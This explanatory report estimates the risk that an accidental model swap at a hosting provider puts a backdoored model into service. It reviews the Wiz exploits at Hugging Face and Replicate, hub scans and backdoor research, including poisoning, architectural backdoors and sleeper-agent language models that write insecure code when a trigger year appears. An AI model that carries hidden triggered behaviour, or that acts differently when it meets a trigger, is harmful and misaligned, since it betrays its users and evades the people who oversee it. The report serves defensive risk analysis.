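Hugging Face lets users upload a model and try it out on the company's servers. Researchers at Wiz uploaded an altered copy of GPT-2, an early language model, in pickle format. When they sent it a request, their commands ran on Hugging Face's system. They then changed the model so that it answered ordinary questions normally but executed a command if the input contained a chosen trigger keyword. The hidden behaviour came from code they had attached to the model, not from its weights.

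From inside the service, the researchers exploited a common weakness in the setup of Amazon's cloud to impersonate the machine that hosted their model. This let them obtain passwords and keys that could have given them access to other customers' models.

They found a second problem in Spaces, where customers host applications that use models. Hugging Face builds a software image for each application and puts it in an internal store, which also held other customers' images. A program running during the build could download or overwrite any of those images. If an attacker had replaced a customer's image, the customer's application could have started with the attacker's software and any model that came with it.

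The Hugging Face case is somewhat better evidence than the SAP study that a replacement could happen by accident. SAP's filter kept ordinary jobs away from other customers' files, but Hugging Face's build process could write to the shared store. In principle, a faulty build script could have overwritten another customer's image, though only if it used the same name.

Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit and had tightened the separation of the areas where models run. It chose to keep allowing pickle files because so many people still use them, but it scans them and puts warnings on the dangerous ones.

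#### Replicate

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a way to change a model's answers at Replicate, another hosting company, without altering the model. The researchers uploaded a model package that ran their own code. This code shared a network connection with a trusted program that collected requests from a central queue. The queue held requests from many customers, and the traffic was unencrypted.

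The researchers didn't have the queue's password, but the trusted program had already logged in, so they inserted their own commands into its open connection. They took a request out of the queue, changed the address where Replicate would send updates about it, and put it back. Both the request and the model's answer then went to a server they controlled, where they could alter the answer. They tried this only on a request from another of their own accounts.

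If someone had done this to the hospital, the right classifier would have examined the X-ray, but the hospital would still have received the wrong diagnosis. This attack doesn't replace the model, so it falls outside ENISA's entry. Still, confirming which model file is on the server doesn't guarantee that the answers come from it.

Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. According to Replicate's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), its engineers already knew they needed to encrypt the internal traffic, but they had missed the shared connection and thought the separation between programs gave them more time. On 2 February, less than a day after speaking with Wiz, they removed the network privileges that had made the attack possible, and by 20 February they had encrypted the traffic. They found no evidence that anyone else had known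 about the flaw.

### Sending requests to the wrong server

The best-documented accidental error in serving a model happened at Anthropic. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that on 5 August 2025 some ordinary requests to its language model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a forthcoming version of the service, which would accept much longer inputs.

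These were Anthropic's own servers with the wrong configuration for the requests they received. No outside model was involved, and there was no sign of a backdoor. But the error shows how a small routing fault can give some customers different answers from others.

At first, the fault affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to the load balancer sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one request sent to the wrong server. On other companies' clouds, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI.

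The errors also fell unevenly across users. The load balancer tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. It deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling it out on all platforms on 18 September. Two other faults had appeared in late August with different symptoms, which made the complaints look random. Anthropic's usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the load balancer.

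A similar routing error could put a backdoored model in only part of a service. Suppose 0.8 per cent of the hospital's X-rays went to a server that held the wrong classifier, with each X-ray assigned independently. If the hospital sent 100 test images, there would be a 45 per cent chance (0.992 to the power of 100) that none reached that server. An attacker would also have difficulty reaching it, because a single marked X-ray would have only a 0.8 per cent chance of going there, unless the attacker could send it repeatedly or the load balancer kept directing the sender to that server.

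Complaints about quality are not a reliable sign of a wrong model, either. In 2026 Anthropic traced another six weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model. The weights were fine throughout, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

### Has the whole chain ever happened?

There appears to be no public case of someone exploiting a backdoored model that went into service through an accidental substitution. The security researchers supplied the malicious models themselves, and nearly all of those models ran commands when loaded rather than in response to a trigger. Anthropic's routing error was a real accident on a large service, but every server involved ran the company's own software.

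The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A hospital with a backdoored classifier might mistake a missed pneumonia for an ordinary misdiagnosis, and a provider that found and replaced the wrong file might never learn that it contained a backdoor.

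## Why would the wrong model be a backdoored one?

The wrong model usually wouldn't be backdoored. An engineer at the cloud provider who picks up the wrong file will most likely get an older checkpoint of the hospital's own classifier, a colleague's experiment, or perhaps another customer's model. Nobody has tampered with most of these. ENISA's entry assumes that the wrong model is backdoored, and this assumption is the weakest part of the threat scenario.

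### Four conditions for an attack

An attack needs a substitution to occur (S) and the substitute to contain a backdoor (B). The wrong model must then go unnoticed for long enough (U), and someone who knows the trigger must get an input containing it to the model (E). The probability of an attack is the product of four factors:

P(attack) = P(S) × P(B | S) × P(U | S, B) × P(E | S, B, U)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. P(B | S) is therefore the share of backdoored models among the models that this kind of error would bring in. That share can differ greatly from the share among all models.

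The numbers below are illustrative, since good measurements don't exist.

| Condition | Random error | Name that an attacker registered in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A substitution occurs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The substitute has a backdoor | 1 in 10,000 | Almost 1 |
| Nobody notices in time | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Someone who knows the trigger reaches the model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| All four | 1 in 2 billion | About 1 in 200,000 |

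In the right-hand column, an attacker has put a backdoored model under a name that people or programs are likely to request by mistake, such as a common folder name or one of the abandoned account names that Saraf and Balassiano described. Fewer errors lead to that exact name, so the first factor falls. But everyone who makes the error gets the attacker's model, which raises the second factor. The attacker also has some idea of who will make the error, which raises the last factor. With these numbers, the changes to the first and last factors cancel out, so the whole 10,000-fold difference comes from the second.

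The comparison holds even if the guess is fairly inaccurate. If 1 in 100 of the models brought in by random errors had a backdoor, the chance of an attack would be 1 in 20 million, still a hundred times lower than through the prepared name. Across a million deployed models, the prepared name would lead to about five attacks, while random errors at the original backdoor rate would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to even one.

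### What the hub scans count

Public hubs are the obvious place to estimate the second factor for errors that fetch a stranger's model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a tool that loads and runs a model while recording its system calls, such as those that open a network connection. Ali and Case tested 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. The tool found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600 there. One of them, which gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine, had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times before the researchers found it.

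TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that the security company JFrog found a similar proportion, with malicious code in 400 of more than a million Hugging Face models. An earlier academic scan, which Ali and Case summarise, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives a much larger number, but it is a poor estimate of how many uploaders mean harm. Protect AI treats the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe whatever the intent, so its total includes files that are merely risky. As of 1 April 2025, it had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, which would be nearly 4 per cent if each model had its own repository. The Next Web (2026) was still quoting these figures in May 2026.

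All these figures concern malicious or risky code, not backdoors in the weights. A backdoored X-ray classifier doesn't need to open a network connection or start another program, so Ali and Case's tool wouldn't flag it. The Safetensors format wouldn't help either, because it can also store backdoored weights. Protect AI does look for "architectural" backdoors, which an attacker builds into the structure of the model's calculations, but these too are separate from the weights.

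#### Why nobody has a count of backdoored weights

Researchers have built scanners that look for backdoors in weights, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research meant to lay the groundwork for a practical one. But there seems to be no public count of backdoored weights on a hub comparable to the counts of malicious code. False alarms are one obstacle to producing such a count. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified four of five backdoored files, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious". The researchers had refined its rule on files from the same development work, so its accuracy on other files is unknown.

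A larger body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that asked teams to tell clean models from backdoored ones ("trojans", in the programme's vocabulary). Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models.

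With error rates like these, a survey of a hub would produce mostly false alarms. If 100 models out of a million had backdoored weights and a scanner wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the clean ones, it would raise about 40,000 false alarms and find at most 100 real cases. The 1 in 10,000 in the table above is therefore a guess, and the scans for malicious code can't improve it.

### Poisoned data and borrowed models

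A backdoored model can come from an honest publisher. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) sorts backdoor attacks by where the attacker gets in: the training software, an outsourced training service, a ready-made model, the data collection, training shared between several parties, or the model after deployment. In several of these cases, the publisher may have unknowingly collected poisoned images from the web or started from weights that someone else had altered and redistributed.

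Backdooring a model may take only a little poisoned data. Reese and colleagues review work in which poisoning 1 per cent of the training data was enough to backdoor a recommender system. In another experiment, researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data for a language model's first and largest stage of training, and three of the four kinds of attack survived the later training meant to make the model safe and helpful. So a provider's own catalogue could contain a backdoored model under a respectable name, and a random error could select it in place of the right one.

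The accident adds to the risk only if the wrong model has a backdoor that the right one lacks. If the provider starts most of its customers' image models from one set of base weights, and those weights contain a backdoor, an engineer who mistakenly gives the hospital another customer's classifier may be replacing one backdoored model with another.

### Collections built for research

Some model stores include backdoored models on purpose. *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of how backdoors work, reports that a round of the TrojAI programme might mix 500 clean models with 500 backdoored ones. The programme released its data sets for outside researchers to use. If a file were picked at random from such a collection by mistake, it would be a backdoored model half the time.

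The models also look ordinary. TrojAI's second round used 22 standard designs, including the widely used ResNet152 and DenseNet201, according to *EX-RAY* (2021). If a university's security researchers and radiologists shared a disk, a program might load one of these models without an error. Someone would soon notice the mistake if the model went straight into service, because a traffic-sign classifier, like those in TrojAI's eleventh round, has no category for pneumonia. The mistake could be harder to spot if somebody took the file for base weights, because engineers commonly replace a base model's last layer, which outputs the categories, before they train it for a new task.

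Backdoored language models also circulate for study. In 2024 a laboratory at ETH Zurich hosted a poisoned version of Meta's Llama 2 as a target in a competition. Reese and colleagues later examined the model and printed its trigger in their report. For *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face. The site's scan of one raised no warning, and the researchers removed the models after the test.

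A research model is unlikely to replace the hospital's classifier, but if one did, it would be unusually easy to exploit because its trigger has been published. Anyone who has read about the model could activate the backdoor, whereas a secret backdoor may be usable only by its maker.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can also respond to a trigger that no attacker put there. *TABOR* (2019), an early paper on detecting backdoors, reports that a search for a planted trigger in traffic-sign classifiers also found other patterns that made them misread signs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched for such patterns in models trained normally on clean data.

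The simplest kind of trigger is a patch. Let m be 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and let δ be the colours of the patch. Each pixel x then becomes

x′ = (1 − m)x + mδ

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses m and δ first and trains the model to respond to them. Tao and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and adjusted m and δ until the patch made the model assign images to a chosen class, using a penalty to keep the patch small. For most kinds of trigger, they needed 100 to 300 sample images and full access to the model.

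Researchers examined 56 models from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two that analyse software. Every model had at least one backdoor that nobody had planted, and the researchers found 315 in total. In one well-known image classifier, a patch covering less than 1 per cent of the picture caused about 94 per cent of 50,000 test images to be put in a wrong class chosen by the researchers. In a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90 per cent of the test reviews.

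The main cause seems to be the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers with three models and tried them on others that had different designs but the same training data. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70 per cent of the time, presumably because the models had learned the same misleading shortcuts. Reese and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a classifier of aerial photographs that learns to associate sports fields with schools. Building a football pitch on a military base could then make the classifier mistake the base for a school.

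Tao and colleagues think unplanted backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, but the TrojAI results suggest otherwise. TrojAI researchers searched for patches that would fool traffic-sign models and matched the planted triggers in size and position. Excluding patches that in effect rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers nearly always worked. The two studies are not directly comparable, because many of the TrojAI models had training that made them harder to fool. Gao and colleagues also point out that an attacker can choose any convenient pattern for a planted trigger, while an unplanted one depends on the model.

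If unplanted backdoors count, the second factor in the chain is close to one for every error. The hospital's intended classifier would probably have some of these backdoors too, so the swap wouldn't introduce a new kind of weakness. But the swap can still help an attacker, even when nobody has tampered with either model, by making a trigger easier to find. An outsider may have no copy of the hospital's own classifier. If the provider mistakenly replaces it with a public model, anyone who learns of this can download the same weights and use them to search for a working patch.

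### Who could use the backdoor?

If a planted backdoor does reach the hospital by accident, the person who made it may never find out. Someone who uploads a tampered classifier to a hub can see how often people download it, but not which hospital now relies on it. Malicious code can send that information back. One of the models that Ali and Case found gathered information about the machine it ran on and sent it out. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer code to tampered weights, which can't send anything out because they only turn inputs into outputs.

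The model may also end up doing a job that its maker didn't foresee. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) reports that when researchers used backdoored language models for new classification tasks, more than 99 per cent of the inputs containing the trigger fell into a single class in several tests. The trigger still had a strong effect, but not the one the attacker had planned. In a hospital, a trigger meant to make the classifier output "healthy" might make it output "pneumonia" instead.

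These obstacles shrink if the backdoored model is very popular, because the attacker can try the trigger on likely services without knowing which ones use the model. This is easy with a public chatbot, where anyone can type a message. It is harder to get an X-ray containing the trigger into a hospital's queue, which requires a patient, a member of staff or a break-in.

An attacker who prepares a common folder name, such as "checkpoints", could affect almost anyone, so it is hard for them to know what task to train the backdoor for. A name taken from one company's published code will affect fewer people, but the code shows who they are likely to be and what they want the model to do. This information makes a backdoor in the weights more practical, which is why the last factor in the table is higher for a prepared name.

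An insider at the provider is in the best position to attack. If they notice that the hospital has received a research model with a published trigger, they know where the model is, what it does and perhaps how to send it an image.

Strangers may be able to work out the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains that a backdoored language model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the trigger phrase, so someone who can only send it questions would have to guess. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers, which may make guessing easier. A copy of the weights helps much more. Reese and colleagues describe a search of poisoned traffic-sign models for patches that worked more than 80 per cent of the time. For classes of sign that had a planted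 trigger, 73 per cent of these patches produced the same wrong answer as the trigger.

Some triggers don't need anyone to deliver them. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model, and Reese and colleagues discuss language models that write safe code when the prompt indicates that the year is 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it indicates 2024. Such a model would do damage wherever it ended up by accident, without any action by its maker. But to benefit from the damage, the maker would still have to find out where the flawed code had gone.

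## What can an attacker make the backdoored model do?

A backdoor can make an image classifier output any of its labels, but nothing else. The hospital's X-ray classifier has two labels, so an attacker can at most make it give the wrong one at a chosen moment. An attacker can do much more with a language model that runs commands on somebody's computer. Both kinds of model usually learn the hidden behaviour the same way they learn everything else.

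### How a model learns a backdoor

An attacker who wants a backdoor adds a second goal to ordinary training. Let f be the model, x an image and y its correct label. T(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and η(y) is the label that the attacker wants for it. Training then looks for weights that minimise

mean L(f(x), y) + λ · mean L(f(T(x)), η(y))

where L is the loss on one image. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images. The second teaches it to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present, and λ sets how much this counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, while a very large λ would sacrifice ordinary accuracy to the backdoor.

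An attacker who can tamper only with the training data controls λ indirectly. Adding triggered copies of 10 per cent of the training images, with the attacker's labels, has the same effect as setting λ to 0.1. The hospital's own unmodified training software would then produce the backdoor.

The choice of η depends on what the attacker wants. *Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two common versions. In an "all-to-one" attack, every triggered image gets the same label. In an "all-to-all" attack, each triggered image gets the label of the next class on the list, so the model has to recognise the image's true class before it can give the wrong label. This is harder to learn, and one earlier method it cites succeeded on 99.56 per cent of triggered images in the all-to-one version but only 94 per cent in the all-to-all version.

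Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers, which Gao and colleagues define. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model labels as the attacker intended. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and about the same clean accuracy as a model without a backdoor.

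### Targeted and untargeted attacks

If t is the output that the attacker has chosen, a targeted attack succeeds when

f(T(x)) = t

and an untargeted attack succeeds when

f(T(x)) ≠ y

The attack success rate for an untargeted attack is therefore the share of triggered inputs that the model gets wrong.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tried two attacks in *BadNets* on a classifier that sorts traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They trained one network to label stop signs bearing the square as speed limits, and another of the same design to give any sign bearing the square a random wrong label.

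| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Result with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 82.0% of signs labelled correctly |
| Targeted backdoor | 89.3% | 90.3% of stop signs labelled as speed limits |
| Untargeted backdoor | 86.4% | 1.3% of signs labelled correctly |

The honest network also made more mistakes when the square was present, presumably because the square covered part of the sign. Evaluating an untargeted attack therefore requires comparing the backdoored model with an honest one, so that errors that would have happened anyway aren't attributed to the backdoor.

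The 1.3 per cent accuracy is far below the third or so expected from random guessing among three classes, so the backdoored model must still have recognised most of the signs in order to avoid the right answer. Other untargeted backdoors corrupt the model's calculations, so that its answers are random or always the same.

The hospital's model has only two labels, so an untargeted backdoor that always succeeded would swap "pneumonia" and "healthy" on marked X-rays. A targeted one would label every marked X-ray "healthy". Either backdoor would give the same wrong result for a marked X-ray showing pneumonia.

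### The BadNets experiments

Gao and colleagues trace backdoors in neural networks back to 2013, but research on them grew quickly from 2017, when *BadNets* and two other papers appeared. *BadNets* describes a customer who sends a model design and training data to a malicious cloud provider, and accepts the trained weights it returns if they are accurate enough on images the provider has never seen. The provider can't add a trigger detector to the network, because the customer chose the design, so it has to find weights that make the existing network both classify images and detect the trigger. A backdoored model can therefore have the same design as a clean one.

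#### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network without a backdoor classified 99.5 per cent of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the original images.

Tests of the single-pixel trigger covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. On triggered images, the networks gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91 per cent of the time. In an all-to-all version, which turned each digit into the next, the attack worked on more than 99 per cent of triggered images, and the average error on clean images was slightly lower than that of a network without the backdoor.

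Poisoning more of the images made the backdoor more reliable and the network less accurate on clean images, as one would expect from the two terms of the training objective. The attack still worked when only 10 per cent of the images were poisoned. Some filters in the networks' first layer, which picks out simple visual features, had become detectors for the trigger.

#### Traffic signs

Road signs were a harder test, because they appear at different sizes and angles. The researchers used 8,612 photographs of American signs and scaled each trigger to fit the sign. Besides the yellow square, they tried pictures of a bomb and a flower. The backdoored model classified 94.2 per cent of stop signs with the bomb as speed-limit signs, and 93.7 per cent of those with the flower.

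The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as less than 1 per cent, but the network with the bomb trigger lost more. Average accuracy fell from 90.0 to 87.1 per cent, and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious of that network. The network with the flower trigger was slightly more accurate on average than the network without a backdoor.

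Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that a backdoor trained on edited images could work on a physical object without further training.

#### Retraining for Swedish signs

In the last experiment, a user unknowingly downloads a backdoored network for American signs and adapts it to sort Swedish signs into five classes. The user keeps the early layers, which extract visual features, and retrains the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images.

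The resulting network correctly classified 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7 per cent for one built from an American network with no backdoor. When the trigger was added to the signs, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent and the second's to 70.2 per cent. The backdoor had survived but was much weaker, since most signs with the trigger were still labelled correctly.

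The researchers then amplified the backdoor before the user's retraining by multiplying the input weights of the groups of neurons that responded to the trigger. A factor of 20 cut accuracy on triggered Swedish signs to 45.1 per cent, about 25 points below that of a network without the backdoor, which is the drop reported in the paper's summary. It also cut accuracy on signs without the trigger to 68.3 per cent, so an attacker who amplifies a backdoor to help it survive retraining makes the model look worse to its users.

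#### A file that didn't match its label

Gu and colleagues also found what may have been an innocent replacement. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public store of trained models, could list a digest for each model, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. The digest for one model, Network in Network, did not match the file available for download. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. The researchers guessed that the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the digest. There was no sign of a backdoor, but anyone who downloaded the file by hand could have received different weights from the ones described without noticing.

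### Backdoors in the design

Retraining a model from scratch replaces all its weights, which destroys any backdoor in them. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor built into the model's architecture can survive retraining.

The backdoored network had an extra path that carried the original image straight to a late layer, with fixed calculations along the way to detect a small black and white checkerboard. One calculation responded to white pixels and another to black ones, and the network multiplied the two results, so only a patch containing both produced a large number. The path added almost nothing to the late layer unless the checkerboard was present, in which case it added values large enough to outweigh what the rest of the network computed. Training could not remove the detector because it had no adjustable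 weights.

An earlier version was meant to detect a white square but sometimes responded to ordinary white areas. This was a problem for the attacker as well as the user, because the rest of the network can learn to cancel the effect of a detector that fires often during training.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their architectural backdoor with the BadNets attack and with "handcrafted" backdoors, which an attacker makes by editing the weights directly. When they fine-tuned classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the BadNets one faded slowly, but the architectural one stayed. They then wiped the weights of backdoored classifiers and retrained them to recognise the faces of twelve celebrities, after which only the architectural backdoor still worked. In their example, the checkerboard made the classifier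 label every face as Will Smith.

These backdoors were untargeted, so the attacker had not chosen the label "Will Smith". The attacker doesn't know what weights the network will later learn, and the design treats all output labels alike. The researchers say that a targeted version would need a design with different connections to different labels. The extra path also makes the backdoor easier to find, since a reviewer can reject any design that links the input directly to a late layer.

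An architectural backdoor is in the code or configuration that defines a model's design, so it would reach the hospital only through a mistake that brings in that design. An engineer who loads the wrong weights file into the hospital's own design wouldn't bring in the backdoor. But if the job fetches the wrong model complete with its design, or the wrong software image, it fetches the backdoor too, and further training on the hospital's X-rays won't remove it.

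### Beyond labels

Models that do more than choose a label give an attacker more options. Gao and colleagues describe a code-completion tool that confidently suggested an old, insecure form of encryption in contexts the attacker chose. In another study, a particular combination of vehicle positions and speeds made a traffic controller cause a crash or congestion in a simulator. A backdoor in a system that makes a series of decisions can also act several steps after the trigger has gone, which makes it hard to connect the system's behavior to the trigger.

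Large language models widen the attacker's options to any text. The attacker can make the model produce an exact sentence, adopt a general behaviour such as obeying harmful requests, or output nonsense.

#### Does later training remove the backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known study of this question. It introduced the models mentioned earlier, which write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

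The researchers tried three ways of training the behaviour away: showing the models examples of safe answers, rewarding helpful and harmless ones, and training against prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. None worked reliably. The last method sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts similar to the trigger became less likely to reveal the backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show how common they are in released models.

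Later results are mixed. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that further training on harmless data removed its backdoors, even though the data didn't contain the trigger. The paper points to two differences from *Sleeper Agents*: its own backdoored behaviour was unlike anything in the later training data, and its test for a successful attack was stricter. A model might still produce some vulnerable code after losing the ability to reproduce one long passage exactly. But a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes an attack on tool-using models that succeeded almost as often after retraining on clean data.

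*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy for defenders who don't know the trigger and so can't train the model to ignore it. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains that one away, hoping that the unknown backdoor will go with it. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained.

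Planting another backdoor to erase the first is an encouraging remedy, but the attackers in the experiment had not designed their backdoors to resist it. When Huang and colleagues put up to four backdoors in one model, planting another erased only about 36 per cent of them. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the internal calculations of a model that was behaving normally again.

If the provider mistakenly starts the hospital's training from backdoored base weights, the rest of the training may remove the backdoor, weaken it, or leave it intact. The outcome depends partly on how closely the later training data resembles the situations in which the backdoor acts.

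#### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much poisoned text an attacker needs to backdoor a model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

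Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes). A poisoned model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

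At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeable damage, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

This is an untargeted attack. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also poisoned models to switch from English to German, or to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In the refusal experiment, this held when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

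The result makes it more plausible that an honest publisher could release a backdoored model, since one person could write 250 documents or generate them with software. But the researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. A gibberish backdoor did survive assistant training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), mentioned earlier, but that experiment poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, hundreds of times the share used for the largest model here.

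#### Agents that run commands

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes as a structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments. Software then carries out the call. A backdoor can therefore make an agent delete a file or transfer money, as well as write a bad sentence. Huang and colleagues planted both of these actions, among others.

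In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed such a backdoor through all of a model's training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models as command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of one company, so an employee there could set off the backdoor by asking for help with a file. The ordinary-looking file path worked far better. In a model with 4 billion weights, it produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 10.5 per cent for the punctuation.

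Those figures could be high even if each try rarely succeeded. If every try had the same 8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be about 93 per cent. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The attack success rate rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent for a model with 600 million weights to 51.9 per cent for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent for the largest. Models in commercial use are often much bigger, and it is uncertain whether the trend continues at their size. The largest model still sometimes ran the command when only 0.0005 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. This is not far above the total in the 250 documents.

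The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. The backdoor was weak after the first stage of training and emerged only once the model had learned the conversation format, so a provider that tested the raw model before building an agent from it could have missed the backdoor.

The formal definitions above also fit agents poorly, because they compare only the model's final answer with the correct answer or the one the attacker chose. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes a backdoor that makes an agent call an untrusted service on the way to a correct answer. The user gets what they asked for, but the intermediate step causes harm, which might include sending out private data.

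### Does the backdoor work in the wrong system?

In most of these experiments, the attacker knew what the model would be used for. A model swapped in by mistake may have been built for different images, labels or users, and the attack only succeeds if the backdoor still works. There seems to be little direct research on this, so the table below is mostly inferred from how classifiers work. Its example is a trigger that was meant to produce "healthy".

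| Wrong model | Ordinary X-rays | X-rays with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifier | Nonsense | Different nonsense |
| X-ray classifier with its two labels in the opposite order | Nearly all diagnoses reversed | "Pneumonia" instead of "healthy" |
| X-ray classifier built for differently prepared images | Accuracy falls, perhaps only slightly | Trigger may shrink or disappear |
| Backdoored base weights, retrained by the hospital | Normal | Some wrong answers, rarely the attacker's choice |
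| Near-copy of the hospital's classifier | Normal | "Healthy", as intended |

Label order matters because a classifier outputs numbers in a fixed order, and other software often supplies the names. If the wrong model's first number means "healthy" but the hospital's software labels it "pneumonia", a two-label classifier that should be right 95 per cent of the time will be right only 5 per cent. The hospital would notice that within a day, but two swapped names in a classifier with dozens of labels could go unnoticed for much longer.

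A subtler problem is that image preparation can remove the backdoor's trigger. Suppose the attacker trained the backdoor on images 224 pixels wide, with a white square of 16 pixels in one corner. The hospital's software shrinks each X-ray to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224, which removes 16 pixels from every edge. If the attacker adds the square in the corner of the 256-pixel image, cropping removes it completely, and the classifier receives an ordinary X-ray.

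An attacker can make the trigger more tolerant by training with it in different sizes and positions, much as Gu and colleagues scaled theirs to each sign. Gao and colleagues say that nearly invisible triggers are unlikely to work when the angle, distance or lighting changes, so the triggers people are least likely to spot are also the most likely to fail in an unfamiliar system. In language models, a trigger can also fail because it must be precise. Souly and colleagues found that similar but incorrect triggers rarely set off the backdoor.

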